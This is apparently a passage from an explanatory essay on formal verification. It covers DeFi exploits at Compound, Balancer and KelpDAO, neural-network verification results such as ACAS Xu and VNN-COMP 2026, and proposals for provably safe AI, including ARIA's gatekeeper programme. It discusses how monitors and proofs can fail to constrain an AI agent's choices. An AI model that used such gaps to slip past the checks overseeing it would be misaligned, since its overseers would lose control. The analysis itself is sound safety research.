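Compound is a lending service that rewards its users with a token called COMP, whose holders vote on changes to the contracts. They approved Proposal 62, an update, by 729,781 votes to none, and it took effect on 29 September 2021, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021). A bug in the update let some users claim far more COMP than they were due. That evening, The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) quoted the development team as saying that the money users had lent or borrowed was safe.

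NewsBTC quotes Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, as saying that no administrator could switch off the reward payments and that any change took seven days. Blockworks explains that the company had set up this seven-day process of review, voting and a time lock so that nobody could rush malicious code through.

Within hours, a community member proposed switching off the rewards temporarily. He withdrew the proposal on 6 October, after the vote, because it would have broken other companies' programs that claim COMP automatically. A proper repair passed without opposition. On 7 October the developers announced that it could take effect in two days, ForkLog reported. Compound Digest dates the repair to 8 October, nine days after the faulty update.

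By the middle of the month, users had returned 163,000 COMP, and another 130,000 had never left the contract. About 200,000 were still missing. According to the first reports, 280,000 COMP worth 80 million dollars were at risk. At that price, the missing tokens were worth about 57 million dollars.

The time lock worked as designed, but it protects users only if someone finds the fault during the wait. It would have been safer to also give someone the power to pause payments at once, but not to alter the code. Compound's withdrawn proposal shows that a pause can do damage too. For the shop, it would be reasonable to let anyone on duty stop all refunds, but to require approval and a waiting period before anyone raises the 500-euro limit.

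A solvency check on each claim might not have helped, because the bug inflated the contract's record of what it owed. A separate daily cap on rewards would have limited the loss.

### Balancer: proofs that stayed true while the money left

Balancer is an exchange built from smart contracts. Each of its pools holds two or more tokens that users can swap for one another, and people who supply the tokens receive shares in the pool. On 3 November 2025, attackers drained pools of an older version, Balancer v2, on several blockchains. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the loss at over 125 million dollars, including losses from copies of Balancer run by others, with about 45 million reportedly recovered.

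On exchanges, an "invariant" is a number, calculated from a pool's balances, that no swap should lower. In the simplest pools it is the product of two balances. If a pool holds 100 of token A and 100 of token B, the product is 10,000. Someone who takes 20 B has to pay 25 A, because 125 × 80 is also 10,000. Balancer's stable pools use a more complicated formula for the same purpose.

Before applying the formula, the contract multiplied the requested amount by an exchange rate and rounded the result down. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, give an example in which 17 units times a rate of about 1.058 should give 17.99, but the contract rounds this to 17 and charges the buyer for about 5% less than he takes. With ordinary amounts, which have many more digits, the error is negligible. The attackers created conditions in which it was significant and triggered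 it many times, which lowered the pool's invariant and, with it, the value of each share.

Four firms had reviewed parts of Balancer v2. Three of them have since published accounts of their work:

| Reviewer | When | What it examined | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenZeppelin | February–March and August–September 2021 | earlier types of pool | the vulnerable types, which were new or outside its scope |
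| Trail of Bits | October 2021 | a related type of pool | it reported the rounding problem, with "undetermined severity" |
| Certora | 2022 | proofs about shares in the stable pools | rounding in individual swaps |
| Trail of Bits | September 2022 | the type of pool that attackers later drained | the library of mathematical functions, which was out of scope |

According to a comment in the code, the effect of the rounding should be minimal. An early version also included the claim that there was no error unless someone replaced the function that supplies the multiplier. In September 2021, Balancer's developers added a type of pool that replaced this function.

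Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) reports that the company had proved two properties. Users' shares never add up to more than the pool has issued, and nobody can create new shares without adding assets. Certora's account doesn't suggest that the attack broke either property. A share entitles its owner to a fraction of whatever the pool holds, so a pool can lose almost everything without owing more than it has. If the points in the shop's loyalty scheme had been shares of this kind, the rounding error would have made each point worth less without making the contract insolvent.

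Certora concludes that solvency proofs "are not sufficient" and names two properties that would have exposed the fault:

- Swapping one token for another and back never yields more than the original amount.
- No operation lowers the value of a share.

Checking that the value of a point doesn't fall looks safer than the round-trip test. In the loyalty scheme, a single deposit and withdrawal passes the round-trip test even though the first deposit lowers the value of a point. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) similarly warns that the usual rule, "rounding must favor the protocol", misses cases that arise over several operations.

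Certora deserves credit for disclosing its omission three days after the attack and for admitting that it had simplified the mathematical functions to make the proofs manageable, which can hide small rounding errors. It says it routinely proves rounding properties for other projects, so the method could probably have caught this fault if someone had checked the right property in 2022. Trail of Bits offers the partial excuse that few people in the industry considered rounding a serious risk in 2021, and that attacks exploiting it became common only from 2023. The old pools still held money by then, which was a good reason to revisit their specifications.

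Both firms confirmed that Balancer v3, the newer version, did not have the fault. Certora had proved a round-trip property for v3, but only for simplified pools, because the full system was too complex for its prover. Certora relied on additional tests for the rest.

Some of the v2 pools could be paused only for a limited time after their creation. According to TodayOnChain's *Balancer identifies rounding error as root cause of multi-chain DeFi exploit*, a summary of another outlet's report, that time had run out for the pools the attackers chose. One blockchain, Berachain, took the more drastic step of a hard fork and recovered 12.8 million dollars, according to AMBCrypto. A hard fork changes a blockchain's rules, and the people who run the blockchain can use one to alter a supposedly immutable record if they agree to.

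### KelpDAO: a contract that followed its rules

On 18 April 2026 an attacker took $292 million from KelpDAO, another DeFi project, without exploiting any bug in a contract. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) explains that the contract released tokens when a service outside the blockchain confirmed a message from another blockchain. KelpDAO had configured only one such service, and the attacker compromised it. Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, recommends modelling the whole system, including the parts outside the blockchain. A thief with a manager's stolen login could steal from the shop in a similar way, because the refund monitor would pay when an approval was on record.

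## Could a proof cover the AI model's own choices?

The refund monitor can't stop the agent from refunding 400 euros for a parcel that did arrive, because the rules permit that refund. A proof that rules out this mistake would have to cover the choice itself. Language models are neural networks, and researchers do prove theorems about the choices neural networks make, but so far mostly for much smaller ones.

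### Two neurons and every possible delay

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, the weights, come from training. In a simple network, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results plus a constant. It outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative, a rule called ReLU.

Suppose the shop trains a tiny network to set the compensation for late parcels. The input *d* is the delay in days, which can be any number from 0 to 10, including fractions. Two neurons, *A* and *B*, feed the output:

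*A = max(0, d)*
*B = max(0, d − 5)*
*compensation = 10A − 10B*

The shop wants a proof that the compensation never exceeds 50 euros, so a verifier puts the whole range of delays through the network at once. If *d* is between 0 and 10, then *A* is between 0 and 10 and *B* is between 0 and 5, so the compensation is at most 10 × 10 − 10 × 0 = 100 euros.

That bound is correct but too loose to prove what the shop wants. *A* reaches 10 only when the parcel is ten days late, and *B* is then 5, not 0. The verifier lost this connection by bounding each neuron separately. It can recover it by splitting the range at the point where *B* switches on:

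- From 0 to 5 days, *B* is 0, so the compensation is 10*d*, which is at most 50.
- From 5 to 10 days, *B* is *d* − 5, so the compensation is 10*d* − 10(*d* − 5), which is exactly 50.

Together, the two cases prove the limit for every delay in the range. If the shop had asked about a limit of 40 euros, the first case would have produced a counterexample, such as 45 euros for a delay of 4.5 days.

Many verifiers start with bounds that are quick to compute, stop if those are good enough, and otherwise split the problem and try again. But each neuron can be on or off, so a network with *n* neurons has up to 2ⁿ cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that this exponential growth limited what early solvers could handle.

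### ACAS Xu: advice for avoiding collisions

The best-known early success involved ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. A prototype used 45 neural networks with 300 neurons each, so the neurons in each network have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off combinations. The five inputs describe the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

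Guy Katz and colleagues checked these networks with a solver they presented in *Reluplex* (2017). The solver splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to, and it could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. One property was that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". This is easy to write as a formula, with a range for each input and an inequality between the outputs.

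Some of the original checks took days, and others never finished. Three tools have now decided all 186 standard ACAS Xu checks, taking at most 116 seconds per check, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The networks have the required property in 139 cases and violate it in 47.

Each of these proofs concerns a single piece of advice. They don't show that two aircraft following the advice for a minute will stay apart, because that also depends on how the aircraft fly, which the formulas leave out.

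### How large a network can the tools handle?

The competition took place in July 2026 with 13 tools. These are some of the winning tool's results:

| Network | Weights | Property to prove | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | advice obeys a rule | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | rewording keeps the label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | slight changes to a picture keep the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
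| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | slight changes to a picture keep the label | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | changes to chosen pixels keep the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network was VGGNet16, and Qwen3-235B, the open language model in the experiment on repeated answers, has about 1,700 times as many weights. But size is a poor guide to difficulty. The tools struggled more with the vision transformers, which are tiny but share their basic design with language models. These networks had already been cut to two or three layers, and the test let the brightness of each pixel change by at most 1/255 of the full range.

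Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks. This result calls for caution because the test's designers had removed the pictures for which they could find counterexamples, so the test is bad at exposing a tool that reports proofs it hasn't found. The organisers also recorded ten incorrect or unsupported answers from ACT on other tests.

A tool that claims a violation has to supply the counterexample, but one that claims a proof doesn't yet have to supply anything that a second program can check. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal. Such proofs would be useful for tools like the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers had Claude Code write over two months, although it received no penalties. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, while the real network rounds its numbers, so a property that holds by a narrow margin in the proof can fail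 when the network runs.

### The missing formula for "causes no harm"

The sentence classifier is the closest of these tests to a conversation with a customer. One version decides whether a user is asking if they're talking to a robot. A language model turns the sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to put the sentence in one of two classes. The researchers reworded a sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contained the resulting points. The verifier then tried to prove that the small network gives every point in the box the right label.

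The proof does not cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers. A customer's wording may produce numbers outside the box the proof covers, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

A much faster verifier wouldn't solve the larger problem of deciding what to prove. For pictures, it is sensible to require that a slight change not change the answer. For text it often isn't, because "the parcel has arrived" and "the parcel has not arrived" differ by one word and call for different answers. You could state exactly that a language model must never produce a particular word, but proving this would do little to make the model safe.

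Whether an output causes harm depends on what happens after it. Suppose a customer writes that an order never came, and the agent proposes refund(A17, 400). The refund is right if the parcel got lost and wrong if the customer is lying. The language model's input and the call it outputs can be identical in both cases, so no condition on inputs and outputs alone can distinguish them. Nobody has written a formula for "causes no harm" that applies to a language model, and such a formula would have to describe the world as well as the text.

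Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits as well as practical ones. Part of the argument is that even simple forms of a system checking the meaning of its own output are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. That part is weaker than it sounds, because checking ReLU networks is also NP-complete, yet three tools decided every ACAS Xu check. The lack of a formula for correct behaviour is a more serious obstacle.

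### Guaranteed Safe AI: adding the world to the proof

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to bring the world into the proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three components:

- a **world model**, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's surroundings behave and respond to what it does
- a **safety specification**, which states what must or must not happen there
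- a **verifier**, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification in the world model, for example an upper limit on the probability of a violation

Small versions of this already exist. One of the competition's tests concerns simple control tasks, with two to six numbers describing the state of each system. Every check combines a controller, equations for how the system moves, and a second neural network that assigns a number to each state. Say that a state is "inside" if its number is at most 0. The verifier then has to prove two things:

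1. No state that breaks the safety rule is inside.
2. From any state that is inside, the controller's next action leads to another state that is inside.

This is the same step check as in the proof about the refund limit, but with a trained network in place of the handwritten invariant. It therefore covers every run that starts inside the invariant. The winning tool decided all 12 checks, proving six and refuting six. So a proof can cover a neural network's own choices over runs of any length if the network is small and someone has written down how its environment works.

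In another test, the controller flies a drone, and the tools have to prove that it keeps the drone stable. The winning tool proved 68 of the 80 claims and refuted the rest. But the description of how the drone moves is itself a neural network trained to approximate the real dynamics, so the 68 proofs apply only to that approximation.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro went further in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), arguing that proofs are the only path to controllable AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work. Even a far more intelligent system, they reasoned, can't do what is mathematically impossible.

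Their plan doesn't depend on verifying enormous networks directly. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the network's algorithm as a Python program. The researchers then proved, in the language Dafny, that the algorithm adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers that weren't in the training data. People can then run the proved program and discard the network.

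Tegmark calls this a toy example. The same approach should work for other skills with a short, exact description, but it's far from clear that judging a customer's complaint is one of them.

He also suggests outlawing AGI that has no quantitative safety bounds, much as the law forbids selling drugs without them. The comparison is a good argument for requiring numbers but a weak one for requiring proofs, because drug companies get their numbers from clinical trials.

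### Can anyone describe the world well enough?

Critics doubt that anyone can supply the world model. Biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules from which a program could calculate whether a new compound will poison a particular person. Even with perfect rules, the calculation would need accurate data about that person's body, and the data can be wrong because a sensor has failed or somebody has lied.

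Hatfield-Dodds takes a milder position in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He likes formal verification and wants it as one method among several, but thinks many papers claim substantially more for it than they should.

Proponents reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. It needs only the details that matter to the specification, and where people are unsure, they can assume the worst. For the shop's warehouse cart, they could assume that the brakes slow it by only 1 m/s every second instead of 2. The proof would then cover the wet floor too, but the cart would have to start braking 8 metres from a shelf instead of 4.

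This is a good answer for carts, power grids and other systems whose worst case engineers can estimate. It doesn't help much with an assistant that can write to anybody about anything. If the world model included the worst case for every reader, almost any message would count as dangerous, and the assistant could hardly send any.

A second reply is that the guarantee can be a probability. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also allows a whole set of world models, or a distribution over them, so that the proof doesn't rest on a single description. That is more realistic than a promise of certainty, but the probability still depends on the world models. Suppose the proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million if the world model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong in some way that matters. The overall chance of harm is then at most

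*0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 ≈ 1%.*

Improving the proof's figure to one in a billion would barely change the result, because the 1% dominates it. That 1% comes from somebody's judgement, not from the verifier.

The AI could also learn the world model from experience. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning models that a verifier can analyse and whose error researchers can measure. But Yu (2026), who surveyed 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because errors in what the system observes, remembers or learns from feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions. A low average error also gives little protection against an attacker who can look for the rare situation in which the prediction fails.

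The objection about false inputs has the weakest answer. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware with provable security, and a sealed camera that signs its pictures would stop anyone from altering them afterwards. But a customer can show the camera an empty box and say it arrived that way. A monitor like the one for the cart's brakes wouldn't detect this, because a plausible lie is consistent with the world model.

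The replies therefore make a reasonable case for proofs about narrow, engineered systems with trustworthy sensors, but they don't support the claim that proofs can make a general-purpose AI safe, much less that only proofs can.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, started a programme in mid-2024 to try the largest of these ideas in practice. The programme, called Safeguarded AI, started with Dalrymple in charge, has 59 million pounds and runs until the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were to develop such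 guarantees for practical uses.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI to write world models and proofs. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. He had thought it more likely than not that he would reject every applicant. ARIA redirected the 18 million pounds set aside for this work to software tools.

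ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of projects on physical systems, though it let the existing ones finish. Dalrymple became an adviser and Nora Ammann took over as director. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, eight new projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

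Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because a program's surroundings are largely other programs and hardware that people designed, and these are much easier to describe than a human body. Ammann cites a precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, one of them a helicopter. But the new projects mostly check whether code is correct, whoever or whatever wrote it. A proof that code is correct doesn't cover the choices of the AI that wrote it.

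Ammann is betting that AI will make formal models and proofs far cheaper, which would remove a major reason so few companies use them. Agents already write Lean proofs in minutes. But cheaper proofs wouldn't make the assumptions behind them true. Ammann acknowledges that people will have to audit the specifications and assumptions carefully, and she lists as an open question how much the approach depends on the AI being reliable.

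ARIA says it is still building and testing its main product, an open-source toolkit for writing and checking proofs. Its page also features a team working on the supply of medicines. The team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses, and is now developing systems with industrial partners. This is useful groundwork, but it doesn't yet guarantee anything about an AI system in use.

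The toolkit is meant to handle specifications such as a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For medicines, that could mean comparing the risk of shortages under the AI's plan with the risk under the current plan. In this case, at least, people can count the shortages afterwards and find out whether the world model was accurate.
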